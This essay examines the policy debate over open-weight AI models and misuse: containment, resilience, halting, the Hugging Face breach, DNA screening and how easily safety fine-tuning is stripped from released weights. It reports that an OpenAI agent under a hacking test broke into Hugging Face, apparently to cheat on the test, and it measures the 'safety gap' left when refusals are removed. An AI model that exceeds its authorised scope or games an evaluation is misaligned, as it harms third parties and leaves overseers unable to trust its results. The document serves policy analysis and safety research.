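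Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a post on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most plausibly China's, will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for permanent military superiority or severe repression. He argues that this danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes the weights, since the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army and security services. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent those attacks either, he says, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

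Amodei proposes three measures instead. The first is to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. He believes China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. The second is to act against industrial-scale distillation, which takes far less computing power than training from scratch and so partly defeats the chip controls. The third is to require safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

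None of these measures would recall a model that people have already downloaded. Chip controls and action against distillation would make it slower and more expensive to build an equivalent model, and testing could reveal a dangerous model before its developer releases it. Amodei does not specify what should happen to a model that fails. He accepts that testing would have to be global, including China, to be effective, and thinks China might take part because AI-assisted biological weapons threaten it too.

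The accusation of self-interest deserves some weight, since the first two measures would also hold back Anthropic's competitors. But the testing requirement would apply to Anthropic's own models, and the measures could work even if the motive for them is commercial.

Amodei also disputes the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argues that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He wants such questions settled by testing models before release. Tests can measure what a model helps an attacker do, but they can't show how fast a country could produce and distribute a vaccine.

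### When one success is enough

Amodei's virus example also raises the strongest objection to imperfect barriers. If a single release could kill millions of people, a safeguard that stops 99 attackers out of 100 may still fail to prevent a catastrophe. Dung and Mai accept that catastrophic risks require an extremely high level of safety, and they doubt that any single technique can provide it.

Supporters of imperfect containment usually reply that fewer attempts still mean less expected harm. Suppose 20 groups a year attempt a biological attack, each with an independent 5% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If safeguards discourage all but four groups, it falls to about 19%, which is still a terrible risk but a much lower one. The remaining groups are probably the most skilled, so 5% may be too low for them. If each has a 15% chance, the chance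 of at least one success is about 48%.

This reply gets weaker over time. If four groups try each year, there are 20 attempts in five years, and the chance of at least one success is back to 64%, so the barrier has only delayed the danger. If better vaccines, screening and other defences cut each attempt's chance of success to 1% after the first year, the five-year figure is about 31%. For catastrophic harm, much of the value of an imperfect barrier therefore depends on what people do with the delay.

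Cyberattacks usually do more limited damage, and attackers repeat them often. Preventing half of a year's ransom attacks on hospitals is useful even if the other half succeed. Any estimate of the benefit must also account for the people safeguards obstruct, such as Hugging Face's investigators. Safeguards that stop defenders from repairing flaws increase the damage the remaining attackers can do.

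## What people conclude if containment fails: open release, resilience or a halt

People who expect containment to fail can still disagree about what to do next. If a dangerous model will reach attackers anyway, it seems pointless to keep it from defenders, but it also seems pointless to build it in the first place.

### Open release

In an open letter dated 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, companies including NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face asked US policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. They also doubt that closed models are safe, because attackers can breach them, outsiders may not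 notice when they fail, and relying on only a few of them creates single points of failure in the economy.

The list of signatories grew quickly. NVIDIA's copy names 25 organisations, CBS News counted more than 70, and the software developer Simon Willison counted 235, with OpenAI among the later ones (Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*). Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or software to people who use open models, so the length of the list is weak evidence that they are right.

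The signatories compare open models with open-source software, which they say became more secure because many people could examine it. The comparison only partly holds, because someone who misuses an open-weight model has no reason to install a version with better safeguards, while users of an open-source program have good reason to install one that repairs a fault.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts that people who lose legal access will turn to informal channels, smuggled hardware and providers in other jurisdictions, where nobody can audit what they do. Some of its evidence comes from chip controls. In 2025 the US Department of Justice broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors in about seven months. The case proves that smugglers can evade the controls, but it doesn't show how many more chips would have crossed the border without them.

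The paper also makes a fairness argument for open release. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the processors that AI needs. For much of the world, a downloadable model is one of the few ways to use advanced AI without sending data abroad. Even so, the paper does not favour unconditional release. It proposes putting controls on hardware instead of model files, by having new chips keep a tamper-resistant record of large training runs and check in regularly with an oversight authority. It accepts that older chips would remain outside the scheme for years.

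The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees a greater danger in a government that decides which kinds of model its industry may build. It argues that open models make it harder for a government to interfere with access to information, and give people an alternative if they dislike a large developer's choices. Someone who values liberty highly could accept this argument even if open models added some risk, but would still want to know how much. Cato's commentary is little help in estimating that risk. Its main security example is the breach at Hugging Face, which it attributes to Claude, although OpenAI's agents were responsible.

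### Marginal risk

To estimate how much harm an open-weight model adds, an analyst needs something to compare it with. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed doing this in six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that people already have.
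4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

A chatbot that recites facts about a dangerous virus adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against six steps for assessing risk and found that six of the studies were incomplete. On their own, those six could not show that open models had increased the risk to society, though this did not make them wrong.

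The method gave different results for two kinds of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and there was no evidence that criminals had used open models successfully. They judged the risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because people could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, run them on a laptop or phone, and share the result with others who had no technical skill.

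The low rating for software dates from February 2024. Kapoor and colleagues said it depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and investing in using them, and on better models not dramatically changing the balance between attack and defence. AISI measured jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, so applying the rating to current models would require a new analysis.

The choice of baseline also matters, because a developer that compares its model only with those already available will miss the cumulative effect of releases. If each new open-weight model makes successful attacks 5% more common than its predecessor did, each release looks minor, but after ten of them successful attacks are about 63% more common (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). The security researchers who defended Fable 5 by pointing to other models made this kind of comparison. It is a good reason not to single out one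 model, but it doesn't show whether the whole series of releases was wise.

Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework cannot determine whether a model should be released. It does not weigh the risk against the benefits, and it covers only threats that somebody has already thought of.

### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for relying on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They first observe that a model often lacks the context that makes a request harmful. A fraudster and a marketing department may both ask for a persuasive email, and a safeguard strict enough to stop the fraudster would also stop the marketers.

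Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong at the targets of attacks. Mail filters, browser warnings and staff training work against fraudulent emails whether a person or a model wrote them. These defences also keep working if somebody steals a model's weights, whereas a country that has relied on restricting access to models may then have few other defences.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* divides such measures by the point at which they act. Take a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving up secret documents:

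- Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The company could keep its employees' names and contact details off the internet, and the state could make punishment more likely.
- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company could train staff to recognise such emails, and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the damage after a success. The company could keep false documents among the real ones, so that a buyer cannot trust what the thief is selling.

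For attacks on power or water supplies, the remedies include spare capacity, plans for rapid repair and compensation for those who suffer losses.

Narayanan and Kapoor developed their programme further in a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and want to extend rewards for reporting flaws beyond technology companies' products. In biology they propose better screening by companies that make DNA to order. These companies can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check the customer's identity before shipping. Narayanan and Kapoor would also track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to try making dangerous compounds with AI's help so that others can close the gaps the experts find.

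The history of computer security gives this programme some support. When self-spreading malicious programs began causing billions of dollars in damage, companies repaired flaws faster, built safer browsers and operating systems, and tested their software automatically. Governments did not respond by restricting access to computers. Automatic testing tools called fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected inputs to see what breaks it, have long found flaws at a scale no human could match. Anyone can download one, yet they became mainly a tool for defence. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the transition was painful, with teenagers able for a time to bring down major websites, and that AI might upset the balance again.

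They also discuss a practical weakness in their programme. Restricting a model by order requires only one government and a handful of companies, but improving security in thousands of hospitals requires legislation, money, and years of cooperation between agencies that have often cooperated badly. If that work isn't done, relying on resilience leaves hospitals protected by neither model restrictions nor better security.

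Some restrictions are compatible with resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor think that limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They object to lasting limits on who can have powerful AI, which they expect to require increasingly intrusive enforcement as training gets cheaper. Such limits would also leave many organisations dependent on the same few models and exposed to the same flaws.

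### Not building the capability

The strongest argument for stopping earlier comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers in *The vulnerable world hypothesis* (2019) what would happen if some future technology made mass destruction easy. In his best-known example, "easy nukes", he imagines that physics had allowed people to build nuclear weapons from easily obtained materials. His hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly suffer devastation unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve its coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely enough that somebody will want to cause destruction.

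If one person in a hundred million would use such a weapon, then 80 people in a world of eight billion would use it, and deterring or catching 79 of them would not be enough.

In a popular version that Bostrom co-wrote for Aeon, he leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In his view, stabilising a vulnerable world would take far stronger preventive policing and global governance, and he does not present a halt to research as the general solution. Such policing and governance could mean constant surveillance of everyone, close to the dystopia Suleyman fears.

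The need for surveillance on that scale is a reason to act sooner. Before anyone has trained a dangerous model, the authorities would have to watch only the organisations with enough chips to train it, but once it is public they would have to watch everyone who might hold a copy. If a capability would be disastrous in the hands of 80 unknown people, an international agreement not to create it might require much less policing than any attempt to control its use.

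A halt is difficult because the number of organisations to watch keeps growing. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* cites an estimate that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 had needed. An agreement with a fixed limit would therefore cover more and more people, and would eventually need some of the surveillance it was meant to avoid. It would also have to include rival governments, each of which might suspect the others of continuing in secret. A halt looks most feasible for capabilities that only the largest developers can reach, and it comes too late for capabilities that open-weight models already have.

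One prominent call to slow down is *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026, according to Willison. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The employees were worried about competitive pressure and about AI speeding up AI research, rather than about criminals, and they asked for the tools to slow down, which is less than a halt.

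The argument from misuse supports a narrower restraint, in which developers leave out particular abilities but otherwise keep building. The data filtering tested in *Deep Ignorance* is one way to do this. Narayanan and Kapoor count removing dual-use abilities among the measures that, with limited exceptions, make society less resilient. Their objection is persuasive for the ability to find software flaws, which defenders need every day. It is less persuasive for the most dangerous parts of virology, although filtering those out would deprive some students and scientists of a useful tool.

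### Whether wide access favours defenders

Much of this disagreement is about who gains more when everyone has the same model. Supporters of open release often cite the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort alarms, detected the intrusion. Staff then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried leading hosted models, which included Claude Opus and Fable according to CBS News, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained the attacker's actual commands and code.

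The staff turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. They used it to reconstruct the attack, identify the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. Neither the attacker's data nor the credentials it referred to left the company.

David Sacks concluded from this that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. Hugging Face was more cautious, writing that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other organisations to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an incident.

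The case is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct a defender when help is urgently needed, but much weaker evidence about the overall balance. Forlini says GLM-5.2 also detected the attack, but Hugging Face's disclosure mentions the model only in the analysis afterwards. The attacker was an OpenAI agent undergoing a test of hacking ability, not a criminal with a downloaded model. Hugging Face believes the agent was trying to cheat on the test, according to the timeline quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face also has hardware and AI engineers that few hospitals could match. A hosted service that recognised legitimate investigators might have helped just as much, though the investigators would have had to send it sensitive data.

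The attack also illustrates that an attacker using AI loses very little when an attempt fails. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the agent's roughly 17,600 actions failed, but together they gradually opened a path.

Software defenders have the advantage that they can examine code and internal records an attacker may not have, search for flaws before releasing a program, and protect everyone who installs a repair. Suppose a developer has repaired 90% of the flaws that a model could find, and an attacker using that model finds ten of them at random. The chance that at least one is still unrepaired is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If the developer has repaired 99%, the chance falls to about 10%. These figures are probably too pessimistic when both sides use the same model, because they will tend to find the same flaws, which benefits whoever searches first.

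But an open-weight release gives attackers and defenders the model on the same day, so defenders get no time to prepare unless they had earlier access. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that attackers can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt new technology. In software, then, wide access seems most likely to favour defenders if they get the model first.

Pathogens are a harder case, because scientists have to identify the pathogen and develop and test a vaccine or drug, and then manufacturers have to produce enough for health workers to give to people one at a time. In his post for Anthropic, Amodei claims this takes years and cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to accelerate Covid-19 vaccines, as an example. US regulators authorised the first of those vaccines in December 2020, within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome. Producing and distributing enough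 doses took much longer, and wider access to AI models would probably have done little to speed that up.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that attackers face slow physical steps too. They need materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and suppliers can screen for suspicious buyers whichever model those buyers use. But screening would catch fewer people if widely available materials were enough, as Amodei fears. Kapoor and colleagues cited two 2024 studies in which language models did not significantly improve on the internet as a source of the information needed for a biological attack. Those studies tested much weaker models than today's, and finding information may not be the main obstacle.

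The case for open release is therefore much stronger for a model that finds software flaws than for one that helps people modify viruses. But one model can do both, so a developer who wants to give defenders the first ability without giving everyone the second has to deal with the virus-related ability before release.

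## How copying a model differs from acquiring a physical weapon

Governments have spent decades keeping dangerous materials away from people who would misuse them, but model weights lack most of the properties that make those controls work.

| | Cost of a second one | Traceability | Recall | Effect of use | What an inspector can count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | About the same as the first | Composition can point to the plant that made it | Authorities can seize or dilute it | A bomb uses it up | Kilograms of uranium-235 |
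| Firearms | The price of another gun | Serial numbers, unless someone removes them | Police can seize guns or buy them back | The gun lasts, but the ammunition doesn't | Guns in licensed stocks |
| Chemical precursors | The price of another batch | Sales and shipping records | Authorities can seize and destroy them | The reaction uses them up | Kilograms, compared with declared production |
| Model weights | Almost nothing | Copies are normally identical | Impossible once private copies exist | None | The chips that could run the file, but not the copies |

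### What inspectors count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants to check that states aren't diverting material to weapons. The IAEA (2014) told member states that accounting for nuclear material and verifying the accounts on site would remain at the core of this work.

The IAEA measures nuclear material against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, a significant quantity contains 25 kg of that isotope. For plutonium, it is 8 kg.

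Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, receives 100 kg and ships out 150 kg. It should have 250 kg left. If inspectors measure 249 kg, the missing kilogram is a small fraction of a significant quantity and may be a measurement error. If they measure 225 kg, somebody may have taken enough for a bomb.

Even with this method, a plant that handles 2,500 kg a year and measures it to within 1% could lose 25 kg without anyone being sure. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, has also argued that the thresholds are too high. According to its analysis published by NPEC, a nonproliferation research centre, it proposed cutting the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, which would lower a 25 kg threshold to about 3 kg.

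Inventory records can help reveal a theft of uranium because the thief leaves less behind. A developer whose model weights have been copied still has the original file, so an inventory check would find nothing missing. The developer might notice the copying while it happens, from records of who opened the file or from an unusual amount of data leaving its network. Afterwards, the developer could not find out how many copies exist elsewhere by inspecting its own files.

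### The file and the machines that run it

Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot released in July 2026, shows how differently the two halves of the problem behave. According to the model's description, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, it has 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights. At 4 bits each, the file's size is

2.8 trillion × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits = 1.4 terabytes

A 1-gigabit-per-second internet connection would move the file in a little over three hours, and one ordinary hard drive can hold it. The real file is somewhat larger because the storage format needs additional numbers. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out computing power, puts it at about 1.56 terabytes, which adds about twenty minutes to the transfer.

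Running the model at a useful speed takes much more equipment. With 141 gigabytes of memory on each AI accelerator, the specialised chip that runs large models, holding 1.4 terabytes takes at least ten chips, and Thunder Compute's figure would require twelve. The model also needs working memory for each conversation. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), but the selection changes from one token to the next, so the rest must stay quickly accessible.

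Accelerators are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and power. An organisation running 10,000 copies of Kimi K3 at once would need about 120,000 of them, at twelve per copy. They would draw something like 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide. Controls on chip exports depend on this. But a single copy needs only twelve accelerators, which fit in one server cabinet, and an inspector would have to find them among the millions in lawful use.

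Most users don't have to own accelerators. Thunder Compute, which has a stake in the claim, calls a hosted service the only option for most teams. At an assumed price of $3 per accelerator per hour, renting twelve would cost $36 an hour. Renters leave payment records, and the provider can refuse or disconnect them, so renting restores a little of the oversight lost by releasing the weights.

Smaller models weaken the hardware limit further. In January 2026, a user claimed to have run Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5, which has 1 trillion parameters, on two desktop Macs with 512 gigabytes of memory each, according to the personal website Alpha Insights. He reported 24 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. The claim is unverified but plausible, since a trillion parameters at 4 bits each take up about 500 gigabytes. At the same precision, a model with 30 billion parameters would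 need only 15 gigabytes, which many gaming computers can hold.

A person could even run Kimi K3 on a single machine by reading the weights from a drive as they are needed. Each token requires about 52 gigabytes of weights, so a drive that reads 7 gigabytes a second would produce a token roughly every seven seconds and a 1,000-token answer in about two hours. That is too slow for an agent attacking a network but fast enough for someone with a few questions. Limited hardware therefore restricts how much a person can do with a copied model more than whether they can use it.

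### Films, encryption and printable guns

The entertainment industry had to deal with easy copying long before AI developers did. In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), Biddle, England and colleagues at Microsoft examined the networks people used to share copied discs, files and passwords. They considered several ways to shut these networks down and judged that they would probably not work, according to LWN's report at the time, *Microsoft examines the Darknet*.

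Freedom to Tinker (2002), a technology policy blog, summarised the paper's argument in three steps. Nobody can stop file sharing as long as people want to share. Copy protection must therefore be perfect, because a single unprotected copy can supply everyone. But there is little hope of making it perfect. The blog called this model "break once, infringe anywhere".

The argument applies well to open-weight models, since one person can remove the safeguards and share the altered file. It applies less well to hosted models, because the developer sends out answers and keeps the weights. A film company has to put the film on the customer's machine in watchable form, so any customer could leak it. The first step also assumes that whoever gets an unprotected copy wants to share it. Music fans did, but an intelligence service that stole a model's weights would have good reasons to keep them to itself,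 such as hiding the theft.

Encryption software is a common precedent for the failure of export controls. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Phil Zimmermann released his encryption program PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Supporters also published PGP's source code as a book, which they could export legally, and volunteers abroad scanned the code back into computers. In 2000 the government lifted most of the controls.

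The controls had some effect. For years, American companies sold weakened versions of web browsers and other products abroad, so many ordinary users had worse encryption, while anyone determined could get PGP. Some software still supported the weakened codes long after the policy ended. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could make many websites and browsers use them, which exposed people the controls were never meant to affect.

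A large AI model is harder to reproduce than PGP was. PGP used published mathematics, one programmer could write it, and it ran on an ordinary personal computer. Nobody can work out Kimi K3's weights from a published description without paying for a training run. Printing the weights as a book would also be impractical, because at one character per parameter and 3,000 characters a page, they would fill more than 900 million pages. PGP is therefore a better precedent for what happens after a developer publishes weights than for whether a rival can produce equivalent ones.

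Printable guns resemble AI models more closely in one respect, because the file is useless without a machine. In 2013 the American group Defense Distributed published plans for a 3D-printable plastic pistol. Within days the State Department ordered the group to take the files down, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times, and copies remained on file-sharing sites. Police in several countries have since seized printed guns.

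Attempts to recall the gun files failed, as they would for model weights. But someone who uses a gun file makes a physical gun, so police can search for it, courts can punish people for having it, and governments can control its ammunition. Someone who uses a model to break into a computer network may never have a comparable object for police to find.

Companies have had more success protecting software that they run on their own servers than software they distribute. Pirates have copied boxed programs since the early days of home computing, but nobody passes around a working copy of Google's search engine. Language models have shown the same contrast. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and somebody posted them publicly within about a week. Almost three years later, the *International AI Safety Report* said there was no known confirmed theft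 of a leading hosted model's weights.

Software kept on a server can still be stolen. In 2023, someone posted much of the source code of the Russian search company Yandex. The leak didn't give anyone a rival search engine, because a search engine also needs a huge, constantly updated index of the web. A model's weights are more self-contained, so someone who steals them gets most of the product. The record of other hosted software may therefore make hosted models look safer than they are.

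### Whether a model can replace laboratory skill

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models can supply the practical skill that a biological attack requires.

The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' filters for dangerous biology were off. In 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on tasks that simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to produce a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

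The main test was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Models may still have helped, despite this result. Participants with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of them completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55% of those without. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean models made success less likely, to 2.62.

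The trial was too small to settle the question, with only nine successes on the main test. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculated that, at the rates they actually found, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success with models. Respondents to a survey described by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* were also too optimistic. According to Hong and colleagues, these biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records predicted 12% without models and 27% with them.

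The trial also made the work easier than a real attack would be. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy materials, set anything up or join the tasks into one project. But they could not ask anyone for help or study outside the sessions, and they had only eight weeks, less time than a determined offender would have.

The most important limit is the age of the models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of RAND and the biosecurity research group SecureBio, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In the DNA assembly task, 29 people in the model group had used both the right pieces and a method that could work, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. At first, 56 people had appeared to choose the right pieces, which put the success rate at 21% and suggested that poor manual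 technique was the main problem. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones.

Bad advice from the models therefore explains part of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, and they think a new trial might find a larger effect. Their 41% is an upper estimate, since nobody knows whether the people who chose wrongly would have succeeded at the manual work. Better advice also doesn't necessarily make novices more successful, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have been published.

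Computer-based tests are much more worrying than the laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting relevant dual-use information despite safeguards. The difference between the two results suggests that models provide knowledge more readily than the ability to use it in a laboratory.

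The gap may be narrowing, though the evidence is thin. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that in its internal studies, novices using a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no link between use and success. The institute has not given enough detail about its studies for outsiders to explain the difference.

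Some scientists at SecureBio think people rely too much on the skill barrier. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Automation could also let people run experiments they couldn't perform themselves. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments on DNA. People still built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some equipment failures, and the demonstrations involved no living cells. Turner notes that the study doesn't show novices could use such a laboratory for dangerous work.

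### Controlling the materials

Even a skilled offender with a perfect model needs physical materials. Many biological projects require synthetic DNA, which researchers usually order from specialist companies. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, calls these companies the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal for better screening is aimed at these companies. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* suggests that such physical checks may hold up better against capable AI agents than refusals or data filtering, though it recommends using all three.

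On 5 November 2026 the US government replaced its earlier framework for this screening with a stricter policy. As NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains, anyone receiving federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify customers, report suspicious orders and screen every sequence of at least 50 units. New benchtop machines must not run any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

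The rules don't cover anyone who doesn't receive federal money. NTI, which works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend them to all suppliers. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) relays further problems raised by experts whom the journal *Science* interviewed. The policy applies only in the United States and leaves out benchtop machines already in laboratories, and some ways of altering dangerous organisms don't start with synthetic DNA. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects that some foreign suppliers may adopt screening anyway to keep their American customers.

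Partial screening works better if offenders can't tell which suppliers don't screen. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which supports biosecurity work. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose exactly 80% of suppliers screen and each catches 90% of dangerous orders. An offender who picks a supplier at random has a 72% chance of being caught (0.8 × 0.9), but one who knows which suppliers don't screen can avoid that risk by ordering from one of them. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and disclosures to leave offenders uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through.

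Physical controls have other gaps too. US border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. But each gap lets through one shipment at a time, and the recipient can't copy it for free and post it to thousands of strangers. Living organisms are a partial exception, because someone who has a microbe can grow more of it. A pathogen is therefore more like a file than uranium is, although it still has to be kept alive and physically transported.

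### Cybercrime needs no materials

A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's network needs a computer, an internet connection and a suitable model. The target's machines are already online. The criminal doesn't have to equip a laboratory or buy materials from a supplier who might screen the order, and the model can carry out the attack itself instead of explaining it to someone who may lack the skill to do it.

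A failed intrusion also wastes less time than a failed laboratory procedure. If a laboratory procedure takes two weeks and works 5% of the time, success takes 20 attempts on average, or 40 weeks. If an attempted intrusion takes two minutes and works 0.1% of the time, success takes 1,000 attempts on average, or about 33 hours, and the intruder can shorten that by running several attempts at once. These figures are invented, but they fit the attack on Hugging Face, in which most of the agent's actions failed.

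AI's progress in hacking has also been easier to turn into real attacks than its progress in biology. The UK AI Security Institute's trends report found that models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in late 2023 and about half by 2025, though they still struggled with realistic attacks with several stages. The breach at Hugging Face less than a year later suggests that this limitation was temporary.

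Some obstacles remain outside the computer. A ransom gang has to collect its payment and turn it into money it can spend, which gives banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and police a chance to intervene. Spies and saboteurs don't need payment from their victims, so the barriers that matter for them are the model's safeguards and the target's defences.

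## Whether safeguards can survive once weights are released

Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's filters, so only safeguards built into the weights can survive release. Release also rules out some defences against harmful retraining. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that defences that act during the retraining, or repair the model afterwards, assume that the developer controls the process.

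Some researchers have looked for ways to build restrictions into the released file. One idea is to make a model run only on approved hardware. Another is to publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Casper and colleagues report that current tools for this kind of encryption can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Both ideas would also stop people from running the model independently, and letting them do so is the main reason to publish weights.

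### Refusing without forgetting

Refusal training is shallow because it happens after the model has learned most of what it knows from an enormous collection of text. *Deep Ignorance* quotes earlier research that describes the result of such late training as a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model still has.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They estimated dangerous ability by multiplying the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security by the share of openly dangerous requests it answered. The multiple-choice questions are related to weapons and attacks but harmless enough that models rarely refuse them.

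Removing the safeguards barely changed the first figure but sharply raised the second. Intact models in Meta's Llama 3 family typically answered fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, while those without safeguards answered as many as 95%.

The gap grew with model size because larger models contain more knowledge. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model (1 billion parameters) to about 85% for the largest (405 billion). To illustrate the effect, the table assumes that every intact model answers 4% of dangerous requests and every stripped one answers 95%. The real rates varied from model to model.

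| Model size | Accuracy | Score when intact | Score when stripped | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 55% | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 405 billion parameters | 85% | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The measure is crude, since each question offers four answers and a model that knew nothing but never refused would still score 0.25. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that a model may be worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones used in their place. But the gap also widened with model size in the other family they tested, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

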